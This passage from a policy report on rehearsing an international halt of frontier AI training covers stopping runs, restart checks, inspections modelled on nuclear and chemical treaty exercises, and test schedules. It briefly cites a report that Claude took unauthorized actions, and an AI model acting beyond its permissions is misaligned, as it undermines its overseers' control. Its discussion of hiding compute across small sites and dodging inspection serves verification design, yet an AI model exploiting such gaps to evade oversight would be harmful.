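Large runs have good reason to save even more often. A standard approximation for the best interval between saves is √(2 × *d* × *M*), where *d* is how long each save interrupts training and *M* is the average time between failures. Llama 3's training had 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days, or one every 3.1 hours. If chips failed at the same rate in a cluster of 100,000, training would be interrupted about every 30 minutes. If each save took half a minute, the best interval would be √(2 × 0.5 × 30), or about 5.5 minutes, and an abrupt stop would lose less than three minutes of training on average. Such a run must also recover from a single broken chip within minutes, or it would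 never make progress. The hour in the calculation is for restarting the whole cluster after a long stop, which engineers do far less often and have more reason to practice.

A twelve-week run on these chips costs about $605 million, so the test adds less than 0.4%. A real 30-day halt would idle the same chips for 720 hours and cost $216 million, unless the company found other work for them. A company that willingly takes part in the test might still resist an order that costs a hundred times as much.

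### Data centers that cut their power on request

Data centers already reduce AI work at short notice when the electricity grid is strained. In May 2025 the startup Emerald AI ran a trial in Phoenix, Arizona, with Nvidia, Oracle and a local utility. On a day of high demand, its software lowered the power draw of a cluster of 256 chips by 25% for three hours. The software slowed or paused jobs that could tolerate delay and let the others continue. Google had reduced its machine-learning work during three grid events in 2024 at the request of the public utility in Omaha, Nebraska. When Google announced agreements with two more utilities in 2025, it did not say how large the 2024 cuts were.

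Texas has made some of this compulsory. Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, covers sites that draw at least 75 megawatts. Those that connect to the grid after 2025 must have a way for the utility to cut them off in an emergency. The grid operator can also tell large sites with enough backup generation to switch to it or reduce their demand. China's Sichuan province used similar powers on factories in August 2022, when drought had reduced hydropower. It ordered many of them to close for six days and then extended the order.

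These cases show that a data center can respond to an outside signal within minutes and decide in advance which jobs to slow or stop. An operator that has labeled its jobs for a grid emergency has already done part of the work of identifying them for a halt. The cases are weaker evidence that a site could carry out the halt itself, because training continues at 75% power and three hours is a small fraction of 30 days. A site in Texas could even meet its duty to the grid by starting its generators and keeping every run going, since that duty concerns how much electricity the site draws from the grid, while a halt depends on what its chips are computing.

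Grid operators should also help plan any live test of a large run, because a sudden fall in demand can be as troublesome as a shortage of power. In July 2024, a power line fault in northern Virginia led about 60 data centers to switch to backup power almost simultaneously. Demand fell by about 1,500 megawatts, and operators had to act to keep the voltage from rising too far. Colossus 2 and New Carlisle have a combined capacity of nearly 2,300 megawatts. If a halt order set the same stop time for both, they could cause a larger drop than the one in Virginia unless they reduced their load gradually. The stop time should therefore be a deadline, and each site should be free to finish earlier on a schedule agreed with its grid operator.

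### Disputes over scope

Even engineers who want to comply will disagree about which jobs an order covers. The mock order stops all listed runs and any other run on more than 20,000 H100 equivalents, so it would not cover a new run on 19,000. At typical efficiency, each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. In about 15 days, halfway through the halt, the new run would pass 10²⁵ calculations, a ceiling that Al Ramiah and colleagues cite from regulatory proposals. An order should therefore limit total computation as well as the number of chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that any fixed ceiling becomes outdated as training methods improve, so they want experts to revise it regularly.

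| Disputed job | Argument for letting it continue | Argument for stopping it | Rule to try in an exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) | it is small and often fixes faults | it can add dangerous skills cheaply | allow listed repairs below a low limit |
| Small experiments | each is far below the threshold | hundreds together can prepare the next large run | cap each developer's total |
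| Safety research | a halt is meant to buy time for it | it can use the same methods that make models more capable | an outside evaluator approves each job |
| Generating practice attempts for RL | no weights change | the attempts feed the next round of training | count them as part of the run they feed |
| One run split across sites | each site is below the threshold | the sites are training one model | count by model, not by building |

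A limit on total computation is hard to apply to fine-tuning. If the limit counts only new computation, almost all fine-tuning falls below it. If it also counts the computation used to train the original model, a company can't even correct a chatbot that has started giving dangerous medical advice. The payroll scenario raises the same problem. Alder presents a retrained model on Day 26, so it must have trained during the halt. The mock order allows this only if Alder used no more than 20,000 H100 equivalents and did not resume the listed run. States B and C may well say they never meant to allow it.

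People who otherwise agree about a halt disagree about how to treat safety research. OpenAI put it first in August, which made sense for one company repairing its own systems. In a halt, though, rivals would suspect that anything called safety research was ordinary research under another name. Some research is both, since reinforcement learning that makes a model more honest about its work may also make it more useful. Requiring approval for safety research would reduce the suspicion but cause delays, and the evaluators would have to see confidential research plans.

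Suppose Alder trains one model across two countries, using machines in State A and a rented data center in State C. State C's order arrives first, and the machines there stop. Some training software can carry on with fewer chips, so State C could truthfully report a stop while the same model continued training in State A. The order should name the run and all its sites, and one of the two governments should be responsible for declaring that the whole run has stopped. That government also needs to know where every copy of the checkpoint is, because the copy in State C is subject to State C's law.

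Organizers can test all this without idling any chips. They give the developer, the provider and the ministry the same list of 20 invented jobs, and each separately marks which ones must stop. If they disagree about four, the agreement is ambiguous in at least four cases and needs fixing.

### Starting again

A live test should end with a restart, or the developer won't learn whether the stop damaged anything. Engineers check the checkpoint's fingerprint, load it and confirm that the model's error is close to its value before the stop. They then watch the run for several hours, since some faults show up only after many steps. A 30-day halt can cause problems that a six-hour test can't. The provider may have promised the chips to someone else, an update may have made the old checkpoint unreadable, and the engineers who understood the run may have moved to other teams. The developer should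 keep a copy of the exact software and settings with the checkpoint. After a few weeks, it should try loading the checkpoint once on a small number of chips, without resuming training.

States also have to decide whether all companies restart together. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, report that after the summer's incidents, OpenAI cleared its workloads one by one, and Anthropic required each reassigned team to meet security criteria before returning to its old work. Both methods let the safest work resume first. In a halt across several countries, though, a company still waiting for clearance would see its rivals training again and press its government to hurry. A common restart time would be fairer, but it would delay companies that had already fixed their problems.

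An exercise should include a restart message with the same checks as the halt message, because a forged permission to resume could do as much harm as a forged order to stop. The control team can send the message to all but one company and measure how long that company waits before asking about it. The team can also send it while one company's repairs are unfinished. The engineer on duty would then have legal permission to restart but a good reason not to, and observers would see whether anyone at the company had the authority to keep the run stopped.

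## Exercising the confirmation that others have stopped

The last step of a halt is to give each state evidence that the others have stopped. Without it, a rival government has only a company's word and may remain unconvinced, even if the company has stopped every run on its list and kept perfect logs. Under the limits proposed earlier, each state has 72 hours to record "stopped", "running" or "cannot tell" for every other state.

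### What inspectors have to confirm

Inspectors have to confirm that the declared runs have stopped, that nobody is running an undeclared one, and that the computing that continues is what its owner says it is.

Declared runs are the easiest to check, because inspectors know the building, the company and the stop time. Computing that is allowed to continue is harder to check, because a site serving customers looks about as busy as one training a model, but inspectors can visit the site and compare its activity with its customers' traffic. Undeclared runs are the hardest to rule out, because nobody knows where to look, and finding nothing at 50 sites is only weak evidence that there is no run at another.

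Larger computing sites are easier to find. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's draft treaty for a halt that could last decades, gives rough estimates. Sites with more than 100,000 H100 equivalents are hard to hide because of their buildings and power use, and intelligence services can probably find sites with as few as about 10,000. It is unclear whether they can find sites with 1,000, and finding those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

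Intelligence services can probably find a site with 20,000 H100 equivalents, the mock order's limit. But Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could work together on one large run, and that a state breaking an agreement would probably do something like this. Five such sites would together exceed the mock limit, although each would be smaller than the sites that intelligence services can probably find.

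Small hidden sites matter less in a short halt than in a long one. In 30 days, a hidden site with 1,000 H100 equivalents could do about 0.4% of the computation in a twelve-week training run on 100,000. Five sites with 5,000 each could do about 9%. Inspectors can therefore spend the first month on large and medium sites. The halt in MIRI's draft has to last much longer, so the draft would require states to declare every cluster above 16 H100 equivalents, an amount of hardware that cost around $500,000 in 2025.

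### What the evidence can show, and how soon

| Evidence | Within hours | Within days | Within weeks | Ready now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company declarations | which runs stopped, and when | corrections and forgotten runs | a full list of chips | yes |
| Provider logs | which machines are busy, and for whom | whether the logs match the company's list | unusual changes since the stop | yes, if law and contracts allow access |
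| Power use | whether a whole site went quiet | whether the load fits the declared work | changes in the pattern of use | meters yes; telling training from other work, no |
| Chip inventories | little, without an existing register | a count at a few sites | a count at most large sites | yes, but slow |
| On-site inspectors | nothing until they arrive | whether machines are off and chips present | whether the work matches its description | yes, if states grant access |
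| Evaluators embedded in companies | whether known runs stopped | whether staff started new ones | whether research moved elsewhere | only where companies admit them |
| Intelligence | a sudden change at a known site | a tip from an employee | a hidden site or diverted chips | yes, but states won't explain how they know |

What inspectors can do in the first 72 hours depends largely on earlier preparation. MIRI's draft gives states 120 days to submit a register of their chips, and requires an update at least every 90 days and two weeks' notice before anyone moves chips. States need to exchange their registers before a 30-day halt starts, because if they only began compiling them then, the halt would end three months before the registers were due.

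Physical inspection is the most useful method that already exists. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start visiting data centers, counting chips and installing cameras immediately if states let them in, while the vast majority of the methods they review need years of research first. The IAEA already monitors nuclear material this way, with over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals, according to Scher and colleagues. Interviews and whistleblowing need no new technology either. The draft would offer whistleblowers asylum and void any contract that forbade them to speak. Its drafters estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, so a large secret training run would have to draw on a fairly small group of people.

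Among the technical methods, a limit on the connections between chips looks closest to being ready for use. Chips exchange far more data when training a model than when running one to answer questions. Inspectors could allow a group of, say, 128 chips fast internal links but only a slow connection to everything else. The group could still send text to customers, but it couldn't contribute efficiently to a large training run. Scher and Thiergart expect this to require only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not need to see any code.

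Other proposals are further off. Inspectors could rerun a sample of a site's declared work and check that the results match, but they would need a data center that both sides trust not to leak. A secure processor beside each chip could record what the chip does. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years. In 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on such mechanisms and expected strong ones to take another two to five years.

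Inspectors can limit the size of a possible breach without identifying every job. A site with 50,000 chips has 3.6 million chip-hours in 72 hours. If inspectors can account for 3.5 million, the remaining 100,000 are enough to run 20,000 chips for five hours. They can then judge whether a breach of at most that size matters. But the method depends on reliable records, because a false entry could hide unexplained chip-hours.

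### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators, from a group such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. He calls this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down and wants governments to require it of other frontier companies. He compares the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

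During a halt, an evaluator sitting near the engineers could confirm within an hour that a run had stopped. Weeks later, the same evaluator might notice that the old run's team was now working on a supposedly small experiment. But they would see nothing outside the company, and the Chinese government probably wouldn't accept an American nonprofit's word about an American developer.

MIRI's draft addresses the trust problem by having the United States and China supply auditors for selected high-risk organizations. Beijing would find a Chinese auditor inside an American AI company more convincing, but the arrangement would also alarm Washington much more. In an exercise, organizers could give an embedded evaluator and a foreign inspector the same evidence and compare their findings. If the two disagree mainly about sites where one of them had better access, states would learn how much that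 access affects the findings.

### How inspectors rehearse for a treaty that is not in force

The best model for a confirmation exercise comes from the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which rehearses inspections even though states can't request one until the treaty enters into force. Several countries whose approval the treaty needs, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. The CTBTO has held three large field exercises, in Kazakhstan in 2008, Jordan in 2014 and Namibia this fall.

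Mackby (2015), in *Did Maridia Conduct a Nuclear Test Explosion?*, describes the five-week Jordan exercise, which she attended as a technical observer. The invented state of Alluvia accused its neighbor Maridia of a secret underground test. Forty inspectors had a search area of 1,000 square kilometers beside the Dead Sea. About 200 experts from 44 countries took part, with 150 tons of equipment. The organization spent $10 million, and the European Union and ten countries contributed another $10 million.

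Specialists from seven countries, including China, Russia and the United States, wrote the scenario, and only the control team knew it in advance. The designers set off three chemical explosions to produce realistic seismic signals and added radioactive gases to some samples before the laboratory analyzed them. Maridia also had innocent explanations. Earthquakes are common in the area, a medical isotope plant could have released the xenon, and Maridia said the iodine had spilled during a groundwater study.

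Within ten days the inspectors had marked 29 areas of interest and were concentrating on two. In one, an old quarry, they detected two forms of xenon and one of argon at levels that an expert said could be strong evidence of a nuclear explosion. Under the treaty, the inspectors report facts and the member states decide what those facts mean. A halt agreement should probably divide these roles the same way, because the technical skill to read a power log doesn't give an engineer any special authority to accuse a government.

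The team playing Maridia made the inspectors' work harder, as a real government might. It delayed their drilling equipment for a few days and complained formally when a pipe cap came off in an inspector's hand. That is a good reason to put a determined team on the inspected side, because inspectors who only read files would not learn to negotiate for access while the evidence decayed.

The inspectors made mistakes too. Some missed obvious signs. They took too few samples, underestimated travel times and needed longer than expected to find the iodine. A camera and some radiation detectors malfunctioned, and experts thought staff should have tested the equipment more often while it was in storage. The head of the evaluation team nonetheless judged the exercise successful on its own terms and better than the one in Kazakhstan, according to CTBTO's *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise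 concludes successfully*.

Inspectors tested 15 of the treaty's 17 techniques in Jordan, up from 10 in Kazakhstan in 2008. The United States, absent in 2008, sent specialists from its national laboratories to Jordan. Between the two exercises, the CTBTO practiced specific methods in smaller exercises in Austria and Hungary, as its *High level group observes IFE14's field activities* describes. After Jordan, it planned two review workshops and a new action plan by the end of 2015.

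This fall's exercise in Namibia was the first since then. It brought together about 250 experts, including external evaluators, and was scheduled to run from October 10 to November 20 (Xinhua, *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise*, 2026). Inspectors had to search about 900 square kilometers for planted sites (Hartman, *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo*, 2026). If the evaluation takes as long as the one planned after the Jordan exercise, its conclusions will come in late 2027.

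Even an exercise on this scale is easier than a real inspection. A poster at the CTBTO's own science conference, *the gap between On-Site Inspection and Integrated Field Exercise* (2025), calls some artificiality inevitable and points out that organizers can take their time choosing a location. The designers in Jordan added the gases to samples, so they tested the laboratory more thoroughly than the inspectors' ability to extract a faint trace of gas from the ground.

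### What the chemical weapons inspectors add

Since 1997, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has enforced a treaty that lets any member demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member's territory. No member has ever demanded one, so all experience with these inspections comes from practice. Britain ran practice challenge inspections at its own military sites in the late 1980s, while diplomats were still negotiating the treaty, and used the results to argue for rules that let inspectors in while protecting secrets. The OPCW has since held mock inspections with volunteer states, but much less is public about what the organizers hid and the inspectors missed in these than in the Jordan exercise.

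The OPCW's tests of laboratories are a more useful precedent for scoring. Twice a year, it sends laboratories samples containing chemicals that they must identify within 15 days. A laboratory that reports a chemical that isn't there fails the test, however many real ones it found. The penalty is harsh because a false report in a real case could lead to an accusation against an innocent country.

MIRI's draft borrows challenge inspections from the chemical weapons treaty but changes who can block them. Under that treaty, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's executive council votes to stop it. The draft requires every member of its own council to agree to an inspection, and the first members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own data centers. An exercise could run a scenario with the same suspected violation under both rules and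 compare how often inspectors are admitted.

### A confirmation exercise, step by step

In this worked example, three states each declare ten facilities, some that train models and some that only serve customers. Each declaration gives the number of chips, the runs that have stopped and the work that continues. Inspectors from the other two states receive the evidence all three have agreed to share, which might be company declarations, provider logs, hourly power readings and the chip register. They may also visit three sites in each state at 24 hours' notice, the time MIRI's draft allows for a challenge inspection.

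The control team plants violations, each of which makes one of the claims that inspectors have to confirm false. A declared run may still be going, a cluster may be missing from the register, or permitted work may not match its description. If a violation needs real machines, those machines should train a worthless model, with the consent of the site owner and the host government. The control team also adds innocent anomalies, such as a faulty meter, chips away for repair or a log in the wrong time zone. The inspectors don't know how many violations there are, and some sessions should have none.

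Before the exercise starts, the control team should record every planted violation in a file and give each delegation the file's cryptographic fingerprint. If inspectors then find a real violation, the state responsible can't claim that the organizers planted it.

For each site, inspectors report a verdict and their confidence in it. The penalty in the table is the square of the probability they gave to the wrong answer. "Cannot tell" counts as giving each answer a 50% probability.

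| What inspectors see | Truth | Verdict | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| power fell by 90% at the stop time, and the logs agree | stopped | stopped, 95% | 0.0025 |
| power is still high, and so is customer traffic | stopped; serving customers | running, 60% | 0.36 |
| 400 chips are missing from their racks | stopped; chips away for repair | cannot tell | 0.25 |
| the logs and power readings disagree for six hours | seeded violation | running, 80% | 0.04 |

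An inspector who was 95% sure of a wrong answer would get 0.90, the worst score here by far. This discourages bluffing, because an honest "cannot tell" scores better than a bad guess. The inspected state would still miss its objective at that site.

### Finding 29 out of 29

To show with 95% confidence that they catch at least 90% of violations, inspectors must find 29 out of 29, by the formula given earlier for straight passes. If they miss one, they need 45 out of 46.

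This is a demanding test even for good inspectors. A team that catches 95% of violations has only a 23% chance of finding 29 in a row. The Jordan exercise staged one suspected nuclear test, and the inspectors found it. At the same confidence level, that result is consistent with a detection rate as low as 5%. The CTBTO ran the exercise to learn whether its procedures worked together, and the success does not prove that its inspectors can detect violations reliably.

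With five seeded violations in each exercise, reaching 29 takes six exercises. Organizers could reach 29 faster by having inspectors assess sets of recorded evidence at their desks and visit sites for only a few cases. The violations have to differ, because finding the same mismatch 29 times would show only that inspectors can find that one. The result applies only to violations like the ones the organizers thought of, and a government with years to prepare and its best engineers might hide violations better than the organizers did.

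The calculation also assumes that inspectors look at the right site. MIRI's draft limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one country. If a country has 100 suspect sites and a violation at one of them, 20 random inspections have a 20% chance of including that site. Inspectors who catch 90% of violations at the sites they inspect would find this one only 18% of the time, so they need good evidence about where to go.

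### How accurate inspectors accuse the wrong people

Suppose inspectors check 100 sites, one of which is cheating. They catch a cheating site 90% of the time and wrongly accuse an innocent site 3% of the time. On average they will make 0.9 correct accusations and 2.97 wrong ones, so about three-quarters of their accusations will be false. The chance of at least one false accusation is about 95%. If they repeat the check every week of a 30-day halt, with independent errors each time, they will wrongly accuse about a dozen sites.

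If a second team examines each suspect site with the same accuracy, and its errors are independent of the first team's, the average number of wrong accusations falls from 2.97 to 0.09. About 90% of the remaining accusations are then correct. But the two teams together catch only 81% of cheats, and if both rely on the same power meter, a site busy serving paying customers could mislead them both.

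Exercises need many more innocent sites than guilty ones. To show with 95% confidence that their false-alarm rate is at most 3%, inspectors must clear 99 innocent sites without a false alarm. An exercise with 30 sites, five of them in violation, includes 25 innocent ones, so four such exercises would be just enough.

### Letting inspectors in without giving secrets away

The most serious objection is that an inspector could also be a spy. A frontier data center holds model weights worth billions of dollars, training methods that rivals want, and customers' data. Some sites also do military work. MIRI's draft acknowledges that verification could leak sensitive information, but one of its clauses makes the problem worse by requiring the central body to pass everything it receives to the United States and China. A company in the Emirates might reasonably object to sharing its secrets with both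 countries.

Managed access is the usual way to protect sensitive items during an inspection. The host can cover equipment, turn off screens, or let inspectors pick a few rooms at random instead of seeing them all, as long as the inspectors can still answer their question. In a data center, inspectors could count racks and read meters without using the computers. MIRI's draft would also allow less physical access and more automated monitoring at sensitive sites.

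Managed access can also help a state that has something to hide. The test-ban treaty lets a state close off up to four square kilometers. When the inspectors in Jordan became interested in the quarry, Maridia promptly restricted access there, citing security risks. Mackby notes that half of any xenon-133 decays in just over five days, so every delay left less evidence to find. The inspectors were eventually able to bring in their drill.

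Delay could do more damage at a data center, because an operator can stop a job in minutes. MIRI's draft lets officials watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it during the 24 hours before a challenge inspection. That might catch someone removing chips, but it wouldn't preserve a record of what the chips had been computing. States should therefore agree that power and network records from before the request stay in sealed storage, and the exercise should test whether anyone can open them.

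Companies can also share summaries, such as the number of busy chips each hour or the total data that passed between groups of machines. These reveal much less than code or job names, but they leave more innocent activity unexplained. Organizers can measure the difference by giving one team summaries and another the full records from an invented company, then comparing how often each team answers "cannot tell". States can then decide whether the extra secrecy is worth, for example, twice as many of those answers.

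A first trial could use a retired facility with old chips and no customers. The CTBTO held its 2008 exercise at a former Soviet nuclear test site. *Lessons Learned from the First U.S./Russian Federation Joint Tabletop Exercise* describes Russian and American specialists rehearsing test-ban inspections together, using a scenario package from each side. At a retired data center, Chinese and American inspectors could open every cabinet and learn each other's habits with little at stake. A later exercise would need a working site to show how security staff behave when the cabinets hold an unreleased model.

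### When the verdict is "cannot tell"

Some verdicts will be "cannot tell" even in a well-run exercise, and the mock agreement has to specify how states should respond to them. If the other states treat such a verdict as proof of cheating, a government that wants the halt to end can bring that about by rejecting whatever evidence it is offered. Treating the verdict as a pass would instead give operators a good reason not to cooperate with verification.

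MIRI's draft requires owners to switch off chips if inspectors can't get enough assurance about how they are being used. Inspectors or other approved monitoring must then confirm that the chips stay off. An idle chip is much easier to check than a busy one, and the rule gives owners a strong incentive to provide better evidence. But a shutdown can disrupt hospitals or banks that depend on the site, so the rule should apply only to the chips whose use nobody can explain.

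In the payroll scenario, Birch's data center still drew 85% of its usual power after the halt began. If it had 100,000 chips and customer traffic accounted for 70,000 of them, the mock agreement could give Birch another 24 hours to explain the other 30,000. If Birch couldn't, it would switch them off, and an inspector from another state would check that they were off. Customers would keep their service, and State A would have confirmation that the unexplained chips were off without having to prove what they had been doing.

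If Birch refuses, the inspectors should report only that it refused and leave the response to the three governments, which might demand a challenge inspection, impose a penalty or tell their own companies to resume training. The exercise should give the governments at most a day to choose, because the companies that have stopped will keep asking how long they must wait.

Afterward, the control team should ask the inspectors, for each "cannot tell" answer, which missing piece of evidence would have let them reach a conclusion. If they needed readings from a separate power meter for one hall, the operator can install the meter before the next exercise.

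## How often to exercise, and in what order

How often to test each part of a halt mechanism depends on how quickly that part goes out of date. A mechanism that passes every test in January may fail in June because people change jobs, companies move their training runs and courts overturn orders.

### What wears out

If three states had completed a flawless exercise on June 1, 2026, then six months later they would have needed to re-examine everything they had tested.

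| Part | What changed after June 1, 2026 | What could now fail |
|---|---|---|
| Contact lists | six US companies agreed to have internal safety teams in place by December 31 | the order goes to the old office instead of the new team |
| Staff | Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff to projects such as alignment during its training delay | the engineers who practiced the pause work elsewhere |
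| Legal authorities | the European Commission gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2 | Europe's draft order leaves out its most useful power |
| Company structures | Anthropic's shares began trading in November | a pause waits for securities lawyers |
| Data center sites | Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2 rose from 946 to 1,246 megawatts during November | the list of sites omits a large block of chips |
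| Models | OpenAI stopped training one model on July 25 and within two weeks was restricting work on another, Astra | the order names a run that no longer exists |

Companies and ministries could report most of these changes within a week if the mock agreement required it, which would take less work than discovering them in an exercise. Tests are still needed to find the changes nobody thinks to report, such as a night phone that now forwards to an empty office.

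### How the interval matters

Consider a link that breaks on average once every two years, and suppose that only a test reveals the break and that repair is immediate. Let λ be the average number of breaks a year (here 0.5) and *T* the number of years between tests. If breaks come at random and at a constant rate, the chance that the link still works at time *t* after a test is e^(−λ*t*). Averaging this over the whole interval gives the share of time the link works, and the rest is the share of time it is broken:

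broken share = 1 − (1 − e^(−λ*T*)) / (λ*T*)

| Time between tests | Broken on average | Broken just before the next test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 37% | 63% |
| 1 year | 21% | 39% |
| 3 months | 6% | 12% |
| 1 month | 2% | 4% |

When tests are frequent, the broken share is close to λ*T*/2, because a break comes on average halfway between two tests. To keep a link broken no more than about 5% of the time, organizers should test it at intervals of a tenth of its average life. A link that lasts two years needs a test about every ten weeks, and one that lasts six months needs a test every two or three weeks.

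A chain needs more frequent tests than any one of its links. The five-state halt discussed earlier has 16 steps. If each step depends on one such link and the links break independently, a link breaks eight times a year on average. If organizers test all the links on the same day, the formula with λ = 8 implies that at least one link is broken 88% of the time with yearly tests, 57% with quarterly tests and 27% with monthly tests.

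Slow repairs can cancel out the benefit of frequent tests. If organizers test a link monthly and each repair takes a month, the link is down about 6% of the time, compared with 2% if repairs are immediate. If repairs take three months, it is down about 13% of the time, which is worse than testing quarterly with immediate repairs.

The formula also assumes that breaks are spread evenly over time, but an election can replace a whole ministry in a week. And it assumes that a test finds every fault. A monthly message will never reveal that a statute doesn't cover training, so that fault could last for years even if every message is answered.

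The rate at which links break is hard to measure. Two years of monthly tests at three contact points give six years of observation in total. If the tests reveal three faults, the best estimate is one break per contact point every two years, but the 95% confidence interval runs from one every eight months to one every ten years. A new program should assume that links break often, and test less frequently only when its data justify it.

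### Schedules in other fields

The nuclear, energy and health programs all test some things far more often than others. The IAEA held 13 ConvEx exercises in the year to mid-2025. At least eight of them practiced a particular task, such as assessing how an accident might develop, and six states, including Pakistan and Slovenia, took turns as hosts. ConvEx-3 exercises, the largest kind, have been a little over three years apart on average. Romania hosted the first in 2005 and the seventh in June 2025. More than 75 countries and 10 international organizations took part in the latest one, which lasted 36 hours, according to the IAEA's *Global Nuclear Emergency Exercise Concludes, Testing International Response in Simulated Reactor Accident* (2025). If a link failed after two years on average and only ConvEx-3 tested it, it would be broken about half the time.

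The International Energy Agency (IEA), whose members hold emergency oil stocks and can release them together, plans an exercise every two years. One reason is to keep the response system working despite staff turnover, according to the OECD's *Compendium of International Organisations' Practices*. Officials first practice exchanging messages and data by email from their own capitals. They then spend two days in Paris working through invented oil shortages. A retired oil executive or other industry veteran usually leads the discussion. The agency needs about six months to prepare, and participants pay for their own travel. Its first tests, which began in 1976, took many weeks and involved practicing how to physically share oil between countries. The agency redesigned them when it switched to releasing stocks onto the market.

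The IEA has not kept to its schedule. It held its ninth exercise in June 2018 (IEA 2018), the pandemic postponed the 2020 round, and the tenth did not take place until November 2024. That gap of more than six years evidently did not prevent its members from responding to Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine with what was then their largest joint oil release, just over 180 million barrels. But the IEA had coordinated five such releases between 1991 and the tenth exercise, and each tested the system better than an exercise could have. Nobody has ever ordered a training halt, so those running a halt program can learn only from its exercises. The IEA checks things that change slowly less often. Other members review each country's stockholding arrangements every five years, according to the IEA's *Oil security and emergency response*.

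The World Health Organization (WHO) runs exercises under the International Health Regulations, which require each state to keep an office that WHO can reach at any time about an outbreak. In WHO's Western Pacific region, these offices respond in real time to an invented emergency in a yearly exercise called Crystal. WHO's *Getting ready for the next pandemic* (2025) counts 17 rounds of Crystal since 2008, with 31 countries and areas in the latest. WHO's South-East Asia region also has a yearly exercise.

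A newer global exercise, Polaris, ran in April 2025 and April 2026. The second brought together more than 600 experts from 26 countries and areas for two days, according to WHO's *Countries showcase global health emergency response and coordination capacities* (2026). That is at least 1,200 person-days, not counting preparation. Countries activated their own emergency systems on the first day and asked each other for help on the second, according to PAHO's *The Region of the Americas continues to strengthen its pandemic response capacity* (2026). Polaris is now part of a multi-year program that cycles from tabletops to functional and full-scale exercises. WHO (2026) wants countries to set up similar national programs in place of one-off drills.

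A halt program could copy this pattern of frequent small tests and occasional large ones, but with shorter intervals. Three years between full exercises may suit a nuclear plant that runs for decades, but in AI, nearly every model and many of the largest sites would be new by the second exercise.

### A calendar for the first two years

The WHO exercise manual (2017) recommends starting with basic exercises and making each one build on the last. It also recommends training staff before they take part, because an exercise should test procedures rather than individuals. This worked example follows that advice for three states with one participating developer each. The first two months go to writing the mock agreement and training the duty officers.

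| Month | Exercise | Condition for moving on | Participants' time (person-days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 24, monthly | communications test | by month 9, every contact point has passed the four tests described earlier and rejected a forgery | 22 tests × 9 people × ½ day = 99 |
| 6 | legal tabletop | each state has a draft order and an official who may sign it, or a list of what its law lacks | 40 people × 2 days = 80 |
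| 10 | functional exercise, from the vote to the last company's acknowledgment | every company acknowledges within 12 hours, and nobody mistakes the drill for a real order | 90 × 2 = 180 |
| 14 | live pause of one 2,000-chip experiment in each state | all three stop, attempts to restart them fail, and the checkpoints load afterward | 45 × 3 = 135 |
| 18 | confirmation exercise with 30 sites, five of them in violation | inspectors find at least four violations and wrongly accuse at most one site | 60 × 5 = 300 |
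| 23 | combined exercise, from the vote to confirmation | every step succeeds in every state | 150 × 4 = 600 |

The legal tabletop comes before the functional exercise because officials need a draft order to sign. Each developer should stop a dummy job before month 14, so that nobody tries the commands for the first time on a real experiment. Meeting the condition for the confirmation exercise is only a reason to continue. It doesn't show that inspectors catch 90% of violations, which would take 29 finds out of 29, as explained earlier.

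The combined exercise comes last because a failure early in the chain would leave the later steps untested. If a contact point never answers during the combined exercise in month 23, the control team should record that the whole halt failed, then deliver the message by hand so that it can still test the remaining steps.

One condition needs an exception, because a state without a halt statute may take years to pass one and the other states should not have to wait. Such a state can move on once it has listed what its law lacks. Its companies can pause voluntarily in month 14, but its legal step stays "not met".

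Participants would spend about 1,400 person-days in exercises, and might spend another 700 on preparation and reports. A control team of six, each working 220 days a year for two years, would add 2,640. The total is about 4,700 person-days, or eleven people working full time for two years. At $1,000 a day, that is $4.7 million, about a quarter of what the test-ban organization and its donors spent on the Jordan exercise. Travel and repairs would cost extra, and the live pauses would leave about $130,000 worth of chip time unused. All these figures are assumptions, and the combined exercise is the most likely to go over budget.

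The schedule is tight. If each exercise takes six months to prepare, as the IEA's does, the control team will have to start preparing each one before it has held the previous one. The states will also fail some tests. If they have a 70% chance of meeting each of the first five conditions on the first try, they have only a 17% chance of meeting all five on schedule (0.7⁵). The gap of four months or more after each large exercise leaves time for one repeat, and the combined exercise should be postponed if the states need a second.

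From the third year, the program could continue the monthly messages, test signatures every quarter, hold a functional exercise and a small live pause twice a year, and repeat the combined exercise yearly.

### When to hold an unscheduled exercise

Some changes should prompt a test at once, because waiting for the next scheduled exercise could leave a known weakness in place for months. The test need only cover what changed.

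| What happened | Smallest useful test | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| a new agreement, statute or court ruling | lawyers rework the draft order and look for ways around it | 30 days |
| a change of government or minister | a timed signature test with the new official | 30 days after taking office |
| a new type of model or training method | developers, providers and ministries separately decide which invented jobs the order covers | before the first large run |
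| a new site or compute provider | a dummy job, stopped once by the developer and once by the provider | before the site hosts a listed run |
| a failed test | the same test again | the repair deadline |
| a real incident | a replay with the names changed | three months |

New training methods deserve particular attention because they can make a halt order obsolete without anyone noticing. For example, an order that covers sites based on the number of chips in each building would not apply to a model trained across dozens of small sites, even if every contact point and signature still worked.

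After a change of government, the outgoing officials can't judge whether their successors are ready. A new minister might also object to the whole program, and the other states would rather learn that from a signature test than during a halt.

### Mixing announced and no-notice tests

Organizers should announce the first test of anything new, since a surprise test would mostly show that people had not yet learned the procedure. They should always announce live pauses to the engineers and the grid operator, because an unexpected pause could damage a training run or disturb the power supply. Tests of messages and signatures are easy and safe enough to run without notice once the staff have passed an announced one.

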